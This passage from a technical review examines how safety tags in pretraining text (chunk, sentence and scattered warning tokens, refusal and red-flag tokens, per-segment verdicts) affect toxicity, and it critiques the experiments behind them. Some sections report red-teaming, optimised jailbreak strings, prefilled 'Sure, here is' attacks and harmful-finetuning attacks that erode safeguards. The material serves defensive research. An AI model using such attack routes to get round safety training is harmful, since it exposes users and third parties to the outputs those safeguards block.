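The tags had little effect on general ability. Prabhumoye and colleagues averaged accuracy over five benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. With 1.3 billion parameters and 150 million chunks, INST scored 53.7% and the baseline 54.4%. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST scored 65.3% and the baseline 64.9%. The prompts in these tests had no tag, so the scores don't show whether using the non-toxic tag reduces accuracy. The researchers did add the tag in one text-generation task, where it made little difference to output quality on average.

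The researchers expected filtering to make a model worse at recognising offensive text, and tagging to avoid this. They gave each model 32 labelled examples and asked it to classify new ones as, for instance, offensive or intentionally insulting. Guessing would score 50. The smaller baselines scored between 50.0 and 53.8, so small differences among those models mean little. At 8.3 billion parameters, the baseline scored 54.7, the filter 61.0 and INST 61.7. Neither tagging nor filtering harmed detection. The researchers suggest that filtering did no harm because the filtered models trained on as many chunks as the others.

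### The claim that chunks beat documents

Prabhumoye and colleagues also claim that their strategies work 11% better at sample level than at document level. The 11% is the difference between two filters, and neither model was trained on tagged text, so it isn't a direct comparison of tag placements.

| | Chunk filter | Document filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it removed | 4.14% of chunks | 2.5% of documents |
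| Replacement text | Non-toxic chunks | None |
| Reduction in toxicity probability | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Baseline for that reduction | Model trained on chunks | Separate document-level model |

The 11% is the percentage-point difference between 16.0% and 4.6%. Both filters used a threshold of 0.5 and both models had 357 million parameters, but the filters removed different amounts of text. If the benefit grows in proportion to the share removed, a chunk filter that removed only 2.5% would have reduced toxicity by about 10%. That would explain roughly half the gap, though 2.5% of documents may not be 2.5% of the text. The baselines also differ, and the paper gives only percentage changes for the document-level pair, so readers cannot compare the actual toxicity of the two filtered models.

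Replacing the removed text probably matters less for toxicity than for the other tests, because the remaining corpus has no flagged text either way. The document filter lowered benchmark accuracy by 1% and bias detection by 8% compared with its baseline, and the smaller training set may have caused some of that loss.

Rathi and Radford ran a cleaner comparison of filters for medical text. They trained models of 521 million parameters, setting the thresholds of a token filter and a document filter so that each removed a chosen share of tokens, from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. This supports the idea that smaller units remove less good text, but the study tested filters rather than tags, and its smaller unit was a single token rather than a chunk. A comparison of tag placements would need to train one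 model with chunk tags and another with document tags, using the same corpus, classifier and share of tagged text.

### Where the cut falls

A fixed-length cut ignores content, so it can separate sentences that belong together. Suppose the first chunk of a thread about a road accident ends with "Idiots like her deserve to get hit," and the next starts with "Nobody deserves that. She had a green light." If the classifier flags the first chunk and gives the second a very low score, the abuse gets a harmful tag and the rebuttal gets a harmless one.

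Both labels are right, but if each chunk is a separate training window, the model never sees the insult and the rebuttal together, and it loses an example of somebody standing up to abuse. If the cut came two sentences later, the rebuttal would be in the first chunk and get a harmful tag. Its label therefore depends on how many tokens happened to come before it in the thread.

If text is cut every L tokens, the chance that a cut falls inside an exchange of s tokens is about s/L. For a 100-token exchange, that is 5% with 2,000-token chunks and 78% with 128-token chunks. Long chunks rarely split an exchange, but they put more benign text under each harmful tag.

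A chunk can also contain unrelated texts. According to *In-context Pretraining* (2023), the standard practice is to join random documents until the window is full. The documentation for NVIDIA's *datasets package* gives an example from Megatron, the company's training software, with a window of 1,024 tokens. The first document has 1,536 tokens, so it fills the first window and half of the second, and the next document fills the other half. A later window holds three short documents and the first 300 tokens of a fourth. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained with Megatron but do not state whether their chunks crossed document boundaries.

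Suppose a chunk contains the last 1,400 tokens of a bread recipe followed by the first 600 tokens of an abusive quarrel. If the chunk scores above the threshold, the harmful tag goes directly before the recipe. If the documents in the invented corpus were paired at random and each pair was labelled by the maximum rule, about 90 of the 900 clean documents would get a harmful tag only because of their neighbours.

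These errors are random, since any recipe is as likely as any other to end up beside a quarrel. They make the tag less informative without tying it to a particular subject. Errors within a document are systematic, because polite replies in heated threads repeatedly get harmful tags.

Some developers stop the model from using one document to predict text in the next. NVIDIA's documentation for *core.datasets.gpt dataset* lists an option to do this by resetting the attention mask, which determines what earlier tokens the model can use. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that unrelated earlier documents can distract a model. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), blocking earlier documents raised the average reading comprehension score from 46.7% to 47.9% but slightly worsened summaries.

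This kind of mask would also hide a chunk's tag from every document except the first. In the example, the recipe would follow the harmful tag, and the quarrel that caused the chunk to be tagged harmful would in effect have no tag. To avoid this, the developer would have to score each piece of a document separately and put a tag at the start of each piece.

The label and the context do not have to share the same boundaries. Castillo and colleagues gave each 128-token segment its own set of features but let the model use the earlier segments when predicting the current one. The model could therefore use the insult as context while learning to predict the rebuttal. They also spliced text on purpose to make it harder to predict from what came before, so that the model would rely more on the features. A join does less damage here because each segment has its own label.

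Castillo and colleagues still took the features from each segment alone, partly to save computation, so the labelling step lacked the context that the model had. They avoided shorter segments because those need more memory and training time. For chat data, they split the text at the end of each speaker's turn before dividing the turns into shorter pieces, so no segment mixed two speakers.

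## A tag before every sentence

Sentence tags follow the text's own boundaries, so they avoid the arbitrary cuts of fixed-length chunks. Korbak and colleagues tested them in 2023 on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. That model is about a third the size of the smallest one Prabhumoye and colleagues trained with chunk tags.

### From sentence scores to training text

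For toxicity, the researchers took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and prepared them as follows:

1. Split each document into sentences with SpaCy, an open-source language-processing library.
2. Score each sentence with Detoxify.
3. Put a "good" token before the sentence if its probability of being toxic is at most 0.00056, and a "bad" token otherwise.
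4. Leave a random 1% of sentences without a token.

The model then trains on the result. For a document with sentences x¹ to xⁿ and tags c¹ to cⁿ, it maximises

log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ) = Σ [log p(cⁱ | everything before cⁱ) + log p(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything before cⁱ)].

The code that Korbak and colleagues released uses the same loss for tagged and untagged text, so the model learns to predict the tags as well as the sentences. In the cycling thread, the harmless tag before "Sandpaper worked for me." describes only that sentence, but the model can still use the abusive reply before it as context.

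The cutoff of 0.00056 is very strict. The researchers later reported that only about 5% of sentences met it, so the bad token also precedes most civil sentences and means something closer to "not among the very cleanest" than to "harmful". As with Prabhumoye and colleagues' low cutoff, this strictness makes the harmless tag informative. It reduces the prediction error on its sentence by log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, while the bad token reduces it by only 0.07 bits. But Detoxify has to rank sentences that almost any reader would call harmless, and tiny score differences at that level may have more to do with topic than with abuse.

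The researchers used the same method to make the model less likely to generate personal information, such as names and email addresses. A sentence got the good token only if a detector found no personal information in it.

### Toxicity, red-teaming and benchmarks

To test the toxicity models, the researchers drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each. They prompted the tagged model with only the good token. The average Detoxify score was 0.0141 for the ordinarily pretrained model and 0.0011 for the tagged model, which is 92% lower. The tagged model's score was still falling at the end of training, so more text might have lowered it further. The researchers used Detoxify for both the training labels and the test scores, which raises the same doubt as using Perspective API for both in the chunk experiment.

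The researchers also tested the models with hostile prompts, or red-teamed them. They started with difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and had OpenAI's InstructGPT write new ones in the style of those that had worked best. After ten rounds, the tagged model's replies were up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. The most effective prompt drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. Scores were still rising after the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

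Tags were one of five ways to use the scores. Filtering removed whole documents with a high average score. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the words in flagged sentences. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gave cleaner sentences more weight in training, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) adjusted that weight at each token. The table shows each model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on those tasks.

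| Method | Unit it acts on | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | – | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | Sentence | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filter | Document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Sentence | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | Sentence and token | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | Sentence | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The tagged toxicity model scored 0.7 points below the ordinary one, about as much as each model's score varied between fine-tuning runs. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged model was slightly more accurate.

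Sentence scores alone did not produce this result. RWR and AWR also used them but reduced toxicity only slightly and lost more ability. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a good deal and withstood the hostile prompts better than tags did, but its accuracy on LAMBADA was very low.

### Tags throughout training or only at the end

The researchers also tried adding the tags late, switching the ordinary model to tagged text after 50% or 90% of its training. That left about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens of tagged text. Neither version matched the model trained with tags throughout.

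The paper reports 0.0013 items of personal information per character of output with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. (The paper prints "3.3B tokens" beside the last figure, evidently a slip for 330 million.) Under red-teaming, the model with tags throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-tagged model had after one.

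Part of this gap may come from the disruption of adding new tokens. The researchers tried to limit it by initializing the two tokens near the average of the existing vocabulary's embeddings, but the model still got worse on both safety and ability for the first 100 million tokens of tagged training, which was a third of the tagged training in the shorter run.

Gehman and colleagues also added their document tags late, which could explain some of their weak result.

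### The claim that finer tags work better

Korbak and colleagues address placement directly in one sentence. Unlike earlier researchers such as Keskar and colleagues, they found that conditional training worked "substantially better when control tokens are prepended at a finer level of segments".

They give no figures for this. An ablation, which changes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed, would show the size of the effect, but the only one in the paper's implementation appendix varies the threshold. Korbak (2024) repeats the claim in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, without adding a comparison, and no published ablation supports it.

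The researchers are probably reporting their early trials honestly, but they don't explain how they labelled the documents in the coarser version. If they averaged the sentence scores, as they did for their filter, a document with one insult could easily have been tagged harmless. The coarser tags would then have done worse partly because of the averaging.

In theory, sentence tags should have an advantage because they give the model more information. If 5% of units get the harmless tag, each tag carries 0.29 bits on average. A document with one tag gives the model only those 0.29 bits, while a document with tags on 40 sentences gives it up to 11 bits. The real figure is lower because neighbouring sentences tend to have similar labels, but next-token training should still reward the model more for using sentence tags.

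The paper's comparison of tags with filtering is inconclusive because the filter acted on whole documents and the tags on sentences. In his thesis, Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering smaller units would have required further changes so that the model could still generate full documents.

The two methods also differed in strictness. The good token marked the cleanest 5% of sentences. The researchers later said that the filter kept the best 25% of documents and that the model trained on them about four times over, although Korbak and colleagues' list of released models calls this one "Filtering median", which suggests a 50% cutoff. If tags outperform this filter, the reason could be the method, the smaller unit, the stricter cutoff or the lack of repetition.

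Another team could run the missing comparison with fairly modest resources. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts the toxicity training set with each document's text, scores, average score and number of sentences. The team could build document tags from the same scores, using either the maximum or the mean, and train a second small model with the same share of harmless tags.

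### Writing without the tag

In training, a new tag came before 99% of sentences. To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the model one good tag at the start of each sample, then set the probability of both the good and bad tags to zero at every step. From the second sentence on, the model had to write without the tag it usually had in training.

About 95% of the tags in training were bad, so a model allowed to generate its own tags would often have produced the bad token and then written a sentence to match. Blocking both tokens prevents this and keeps them out of the output. However, Korbak and colleagues did not use the same rule in every test.

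| Test | Start of the text | Tokens blocked after that |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for toxicity and personal information | Good token | Both |
| Red-teaming | Good token, then the hostile prompt | Bad only |
| Samples of Python code | Good token | Bad only |
| HumanEval, a test of working code | Good token, then the task | Both |

With only the bad token blocked, the model can write a new good token before each sentence. It usually will, because untagged sentences are rare in training. Even if only 5% of sentences are clean enough for the good token, that token is about five times as likely as no tag. In the red-teaming test, the model could therefore write the good token again in replies of more than one sentence, so the result doesn't show how well a single opening tag withstands hostile prompts.

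The invented corpus shows how little a single sentence tag guarantees. Suppose the harmless tag marks every non-toxic sentence, and the document tag follows the maximum rule. Suppose also that the one toxic sentence in a toxic document is equally likely to be in any of the 40 positions, and that a perfectly trained model writes the first five sentences of a new document.

| Tag supplied | Chance of a toxic sentence in the first five |
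|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| One harmless sentence tag, later tags blocked | 1.00% |
| A harmless tag before each sentence | 0% |
| One harmless document tag | 0% |

Using one sentence-level tag removes toxicity only from the first sentence, because each tag described only one sentence in training. A document-level tag marking text as harmless covers everything that follows, so using it once matches training. Sentence tags label the training text more precisely, but the developer has to add one before every sentence the model generates to get the full benefit.

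The measured reduction of 92% is far larger than the 20% in this example. Toxic sentences cluster in real text, so a very clean first sentence makes an abusive second one less likely. Some samples may also have ended after a sentence or two, and the model may have treated the opening tag, which stays in its context, as a cue for everything after it. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

### The 1% of sentences without a tag

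The researchers left 1% of sentences untagged for a related reason. They measured general ability partly by how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. They took text written by GPT-3, put one good token in front, and compared the probabilities the two models gave the text. That text has no tags between its sentences, which is unusual for a model trained with a tag at every boundary. Leaving out 1% of the tags slightly improved this measure, with a negligible loss in safety.

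A model trained with a tag before every sentence gives the two tags about 99% of the probability at a sentence boundary. If the model can still predict the tags during the comparison, its loss on ordinary, untagged text rises by log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, at each boundary. Some of the apparent drop in ability would then come from the missing tags and not from worse language modeling.

With only 1% of sentences untagged, the model gets very little practice at writing several untagged sentences in a row. At 25 tokens per sentence, the corpus has about 133 million sentences. If the researchers chose the untagged ones independently, two in a row would occur about 13,000 times, but four in a row only about once. A five-sentence toxicity sample has four untagged sentences in a row after the first.

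A developer could instead drop all the tags after a random point in some documents to give the model practice with long untagged stretches. The model would then write more fluently but not necessarily more cleanly, because those stretches would contain the usual mixture of clean and toxic sentences.

The samples are limited to 128 tokens, which is about five sentences at 25 tokens each, and only the first sentence has its own tag. A 500-token answer would have 20 sentences, and the low toxicity scores don't show whether the effect of the opening tag lasts that long.

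### Lines of Python

With code, the researchers could make sampling more like training. They tagged each line of 1.5 million Python files according to PEP 8, Python's standard style guide. A line got the good token if an automatic checker found no violations in it. Whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it, so the labels are not entirely local.

When sampling code to check its style, the researchers blocked only the bad token. The model could put a good token before each new line, as in training, and the researchers deleted these tokens afterwards. To compare the model's predictions with those of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, they inserted a good token between the lines Codex had written.

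These results don't show that renewing the tag helps, because the three tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of renewal. Style was the only task in which filtering scored better than tags, possibly because programmers tend to keep to one style throughout a file, which suits a filter that judges whole files.

On HumanEval, which asks a model to write working functions, the tagged model did no better than models trained with filtering, AWR or RWR, and did worse than some of them. In this test, the researchers blocked both tag tokens after the first tag, so the model wrote later lines without its usual cue. That may have lowered its score, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AWR and RWR use no tags and also did worse than ordinary pretraining.

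A direct test would sample from one tagged model in two ways, once with both tokens blocked and once with only the bad token blocked. Korbak and colleagues have released their trained models, so this would need no new training.

### What the tags cost

If sentences average 25 tokens, putting a one-token tag before each one adds 4% to the length of the text. One tag on a 2,000-token chunk adds 0.05%. If the training budget is fixed, the sentence tags displace about 4% of the text. Lines of code can be shorter, and at ten tokens per line, tagging every line would add 10%.

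The tag needs to be a single token, because a plain English label such as "This is a non-toxic post." takes about eight tokens and would lengthen the text by about a third if it came before every sentence. If the model writes a new tag before each sentence it generates, the developer has to remove these extra tokens before showing anyone the output.

Scoring the corpus also takes computation. Korbak and colleagues argue that the amount is small because the classifier can be much smaller than the language model. In their own toxicity experiment, both had 124 million parameters. Scoring a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training a model of the same size on it, so labelling the corpus would have added about a third to the computation for one training run. With the same classifier and an 8.3-billion-parameter language model, it would add only about 0.5%. A developer can also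 score the corpus once and reuse the labels for many training runs.

### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published a test of sentence tags in pretraining a larger model. The larger experiments described above used chunk tags or document prefixes. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as later work that got good results for toxicity with tokens on only a fraction of its training text, but the unit of text those tokens described is unknown.

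Some support for smaller units comes from reinforcement learning, a different kind of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used it to fine-tune GPT-2 large, an existing model with 774 million parameters. Rewarding each sentence separately gave the lowest toxicity of the methods compared, and toxicity fell much faster during training. This suggests that feedback on single sentences makes it easier for a model to learn which parts of its output were toxic. But a reward changes the model's parameters without adding anything to its input, so the model doesn't learn to rely on a cue that could be missing when it writes. The outputs were also at most 48 tokens long.

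Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for finer units in the classifiers that supply the labels. They trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter language model, used them to label more text, and trained stronger classifiers on those labels with a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifiers did better than the weak ones at labelling single tokens, but consistently worse at labelling whole documents. If this also holds for toxicity and for sentences, which they did not test, a developer could start with a small, noisy classifier and still get good sentence labels.

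## Tags scattered through harmful passages

Maini and colleagues scattered their warning tokens only through unsafe text, so a developer has no harmless tag to put in a prompt. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models learned to predict where a warning might appear, and the researchers used these predictions to steer the output instead.

### How the warning tokens get into the text

The insertion algorithm in Maini and colleagues' appendix copies an unsafe segment word by word. Before each word after the first, it adds the warning token with a fixed probability, normally 5%.

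A segment is most likely a whole web document, though the algorithm's description doesn't define the term. If so, the scattered tags repeat a document's label at random points. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a 5% chance of a tag at each token position of a "pretraining example". The classifiers also rated whole web texts, and when a text was too long for the smaller classifier, the researchers cut it into pieces and kept the highest score.

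In the follow-up, the researchers treated the tag token as ordinary text and left the training loss unchanged, so the model was trained to predict the tag.

The labels were too broad. Maini and colleagues compared their combined classifier with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on about 3,000 held-out texts that both rated from 0 (safe) to 5. Their description of tagging doesn't state which scores counted as unsafe. If any score above 0 counted, the classifier caught 95% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini considered unsafe, but only 39% of the texts it flagged were unsafe by that standard. With a cutoff of 3, those figures were 87% and 37%. Either way, most of the tagged documents would be ones that GPT-4o-mini rated below the cutoff.

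### What the model learns to predict

Maini and colleagues don't derive what the predicted probability of a tag should mean, but it follows from the insertion rule if the model has learned the training text perfectly. Let q be the probability, judging only from the words so far, that the segment has an unsafe label. At the first position where a tag could appear, the model should give it a probability of

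p(tag) = 0.05 × q.

A prediction of 4.5% therefore means a 90% chance of an unsafe label, and no prediction should exceed 5%.

The absence of tags is also evidence. An unsafe segment gets through m positions without a tag with probability 0.95ᵐ, while a safe segment always does. Bayes' rule then gives

p(tag | no tag in m positions) = 0.05 × q × 0.95ᵐ / (q × 0.95ᵐ + 1 − q).

| Chance of an unsafe label from the words alone | No earlier positions | 20 untagged positions | 60 untagged positions | 200 untagged positions |
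|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.0016% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.22% | 0.00018% |

The numbers in the table are the ideal probabilities that a tag comes next. They fall quickly because long unsafe passages without a tag are very rare in training. This could be a problem when the model is used, because users' prompts have no tags, and a model fresh from pretraining would treat a long harmful prompt as safe text. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, probably corrects some of this. Maini and colleagues added tagged completions at that stage, so the model also learned from harmful responses that contained tags.

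The first tag shows that the segment is labeled unsafe. From then on, the ideal probability of a tag is 5% at every position, whatever the text says, so later tags add no information about the label. An unsafe segment has a 36% chance of still having no tag after 20 positions and a 5% chance after 60. The model therefore learns the link between content and tag mostly from the start of each segment.

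In a long document, the model can have to judge the label from the words more than once, because the earlier tags are no longer in context when the document continues into another training window. The research group locuslab's model page, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a window of 2,048 tokens.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Safe Data* that a random tag can come before the harm it is meant to mark. In the invented corpus, this would usually happen. Suppose each sentence has 25 tokens and the one toxic sentence is equally likely to be in any of the 40 positions. With a 5% chance of a tag at each token, the first tag comes before the toxic sentence in about 97% of the toxic documents. The model then has to predict that tag from benign sentences alone.

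An early tag can still be useful if the opening gives some sign of what follows. A thread that begins with complaints about an ethnic group may not turn abusive until its tenth sentence. Tags in the first nine sentences teach the model that such an opening often leads to harm, which could give a developer time to change the output. The openings in the invented corpus contain no such signs, so an early tag there provides no warning.

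Random placement also adds noise. Even a model that identifies a segment as unsafe with certainty can't predict which positions have a tag. This adds 0.29 bits of prediction error per position, or about 290 bits over 1,000 words. The label itself accounts for a few bits at most, for example 3.3 bits when one document in ten is unsafe. Nearly all the prediction error from the tags is therefore impossible to train away, and it may slow the model's learning of the label.

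### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search writes several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Maini and colleagues added a filter that uses the model's predictions of the warning token. Their Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, repeats these steps:

1. Extend each of the k current versions with each of its N most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended version, calculate the probability that the warning token would come next.
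3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest warning probability.
4. Keep the k most probable texts from the remaining half.

At the end, the search returns the most probable version. The warning token doesn't have to appear in the output for this to work.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account. One candidate reply starts with "Sure" and another with "I", perhaps as the beginning of "I can't help with that." If the model estimates a 90% chance of an unsafe label after "Sure" and a 50% chance after "I", the ideal warning probabilities are 4.5% and 2.5%. The search would rank "Sure" as riskier and drop it first.

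The filter uses only the order of the candidates. An ideal model would rank them the same way whether the tagging rate was 3% or 10%. The decline caused by untagged text wouldn't change the order either, because all the candidates at a given step have gone equally long without a tag. But a real model makes small errors, which could easily change the order once the probabilities are as low as 0.0016% and 0.00018%.

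The filter always drops half the candidates, so it may drop the best answer when all of them are harmless, and it keeps some harmful ones when nearly all are harmful. The search also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because it runs the model on all k × N candidates at each step instead of on k texts. With ten versions and ten possible next tokens for each, that is 100 texts instead of 10.

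The search in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used ten versions and generated up to 256 tokens. Generation stopped if the model produced the warning token itself, and the researchers suggest that a developer could then show a standard refusal. They also tested the search on benign requests. When the safety measures started earlier in pretraining, the model refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of its remaining answers were helpful. The researchers suspect that earlier tagging ties the token more closely to content that is actually unsafe.

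### How much the tags reduce harmful answers

Maini and colleagues combined the tags with three other changes to the pretraining text. They rewrote moderately unsafe text to explain the risks, turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and rewrote such dialogues as moral lessons in the style of web articles.

After instruction tuning with safety examples, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to see whether further training on harmless data would undo the safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this finetuning.

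| Training | Attack success after maths finetuning |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added | about 8% |
| Standard pretraining, warning tokens only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

The researchers compare the last two rows and conclude that the tags need to be in pretraining. But the models in those rows probably differ in more than when the tags were introduced. The 8% model probably had all the paper's other data changes too, since its result is close to the headline figure of 8.4% for the full method. The 30% model had standard pretraining without those changes.

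A fairer comparison is between each model and a similar one without tags. Adding tags only in instruction tuning lowered attack success from 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Adding them in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, a reduction of 60%. Pretraining still gives the larger reduction, but comparing 30% with 8% directly overstates its advantage. The model with tags in pretraining also had tagged examples in instruction tuning, so its result shows the effect of using tags at both stages.

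The drop from 20.0% to 8% probably also includes the effect of Safe Beam Search. In the paper's main comparison, the researchers report safety pretraining with and without the search separately, but they don't say how they generated answers for the tag ablation. If they used the search only with the tagged model, the 12-point drop combines the effects of the tags and the search. Results for the tagged model with ordinary sampling would separate the two.

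*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* shows that the search changes which training schedule looks best. The researchers introduced the safety measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, and trained only on safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the later starts often gave the safest models. With the search, the models that had tags from the start were safest on the standard tests of harmful requests, both before and after finetuning on maths. This suggests that the search works better when the model has had more practice predicting the tag, although models that started earlier also saw more of the other safety data.

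Results with the search were reversed on a harder test, in which the researchers optimised a string of characters to make each model comply. With the search, models whose safety measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more robust than those with measures from the start. The start time made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

Some evidence suggests that tags also change the model independently of the search. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate safe web text from unsafe. Introducing the safety measures earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate, especially when the measures included tags. This supports the claim that tags help a model represent harm distinctly, but a model can recognise harmful text without avoiding it.

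Li and colleagues describe the tags as "substantially less effective" without the search. They also attacked SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, by finetuning it on harmful requests and answers. Attack success rose above 75% with ordinary generation and stayed above 60% with Safe Beam Search. This attack may not have tested the tags at all. The name of the version on locuslab's page lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not tags, and the page's summary of the training data doesn't mention tags either. If Li and colleagues used that version, the model would have had little or no training in predicting the warning token, so the search would have had almost no signal to guide it.

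### Rate and placement

Maini and colleagues also compared tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, with all the other data changes in place. Attack success was lowest at 5%, though they don't give the attack success figures in the text. They attribute this to a balance between keeping the tags sparse and giving the model enough of them to learn from.

On average, the first tag appears after about 33 positions at a 3% insertion rate, 20 at 5% and 10 at 10%. This suggests that a higher rate gives the model more early examples to learn from, but reveals the label before the model has read as much of the segment. Once a tag has appeared, the model no longer needs the content to predict later ones. The results cover only three rates and don't report variation between training runs, so 5% is a reasonable default but not an established optimum.

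The April 2025 preprint says its ablations explore both tagging rate and placement, but the ablation section reports results only for the rate. It doesn't compare scattered tags with a document prefix or with tags next to the harmful sentence. The results therefore show that scattered tags can work as part of a larger method, but not that they work better than any other placement.

### Tokens inside or before a model's response

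Two related methods add special tokens during finetuning and place them in a model's responses. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts one token at the start of responses that refuse a request and another at the start of responses that answer it. When the model is used, it predicts one of these tokens from the request and then writes a response to match:

p(token, response | request) = p(token | request) × p(response | request, token).

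The model predicts the token first, then conditions its response on it. A developer can make refusals more or less common by changing the probability of the refusal token, without retraining the model. The researchers also tried five separate refusal tokens for different reasons to refuse, which lets a developer adjust one kind of refusal at a time. A response may not match its token, so they used a language model to judge whether the responses were refusals.

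In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model to produce a warning token whenever it was writing something harmful or about to do so. Unlike a token fixed at the start of a response, this token can depend on what the model has already written, so the model can still produce it after an attack forces the response to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". The team also wanted to leave the rest of the model's output almost unchanged, whereas ordinary safety training replaces harmful answers with refusals.

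Like scattered tags, red flag tokens can appear in the middle of a text and work as detectors. The main difference is that the model learns red flag tokens in finetuning and scattered tags in pretraining. Maini and colleagues present their tags as an extension of red flag and refusal tokens to pretraining. Their result of about 30% for tags added only in instruction tuning tests the general idea with their own token, so it doesn't show how well red flag or refusal tokens would work after the same maths finetuning.

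### A verdict after each segment

Li and colleagues also used predicted labels, but placed them at regular points, each after the text it describes. They split each document at sentence boundaries into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier judged each segment. They inserted a short "safe" verdict after each safe segment, and an "unsafe" verdict with the category of harm after each unsafe one. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there.

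This design avoids several problems with random placement. The model always processes the relevant text before it predicts the verdict, and verdicts appear in predictable places. Each segment also gets its own label, so one unsafe verdict doesn't determine the next. The labels work with ordinary generation, because the model writes the verdicts itself and stops after an unsafe one.

The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared adding verdicts both during and after pretraining with adding them only afterwards. Adding them at both stages raised the share of unsafe responses that the model detected from 80.4% to 91.2%, but lowered the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct from 97.8% to 94.9%.

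Both versions withstood finetuning on maths, unlike the model that Maini and colleagues trained with tags only during instruction tuning. Finetuning on harmful data quickly erased verdicts learned only after pretraining, but did much less damage to those learned both during and after it. This is further evidence for labelling text early, but it doesn't show how much regular placement helped, because the researchers didn't train a matching model with scattered tags.

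These results also depended on two protections that a company can apply only if it controls the finetuning and use of its model. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the new data, and they ended each prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, which made the model begin its response with a verdict. Without these protections, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after finetuning on maths and from 7% to 79.5% after finetuning on harmful data.

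## Which words the model connects with the tag

Korbak and colleagues said that finer tags worked better, and the usual explanation is that a tag on a long unit blurs credit assignment. The argument has three premises:

1. Most of the text in a unit tagged harmful is benign.
2. The model trains on every token in that unit with the same tag in context.
3. The model can therefore learn what the tag refers to only by comparing many units.

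The first premise holds in the invented corpus, where 39 of the 40 sentences in a toxic document are benign. It holds less clearly when the harm is denser, as in the chatbot responses described earlier.

The second premise is true but matters less than it seems to. Training on a toxic thread makes the model more likely to write advice about brake pads after a harmful tag, but training on clean threads also makes that advice more likely after a harmless tag. Suppose the advice makes up 1% of all benign sentences and has no connection with insults. With document tags, it then makes up 0.975% of the sentences after a harmful tag and 1% of those after a harmless one, so a perfectly trained model would give it almost the same probability in both cases.

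The tag also helps the model predict the next word less once earlier words have made the label clear. In "You are too stupid to own a bike", the tag can help a lot with predicting "stupid" but little with "bike".

The third premise is the difficult one, because comparison requires a phrase to recur and many phrases are rare. Suppose a benign phrase unrelated to insults occurs in three documents of the invented corpus. The chance that at least two of them are tagged harmful is 2.8%, so about 280 of 10,000 such phrases would appear mostly in documents tagged harmful. With sentence tags, a phrase follows a harmful tag only if it is in a toxic sentence. If each phrase could fall in any sentence, fewer than one of the 10,000 would be expected to appear mostly after harmful tags. More text corrects these chance associations for any given phrase, but it also introduces new rare phrases.

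Sentence tags leave a smaller version of the same problem, since "bike" still shares its tag with "stupid".

### Learning from labelled groups

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple-instance learning. The learner gets bags of items, and only the bags are labeled. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. This is the maximum rule, with documents as bags and sentences as items. The problem first came up in drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and an experiment can show that the molecule binds to a target but not which shape binds.

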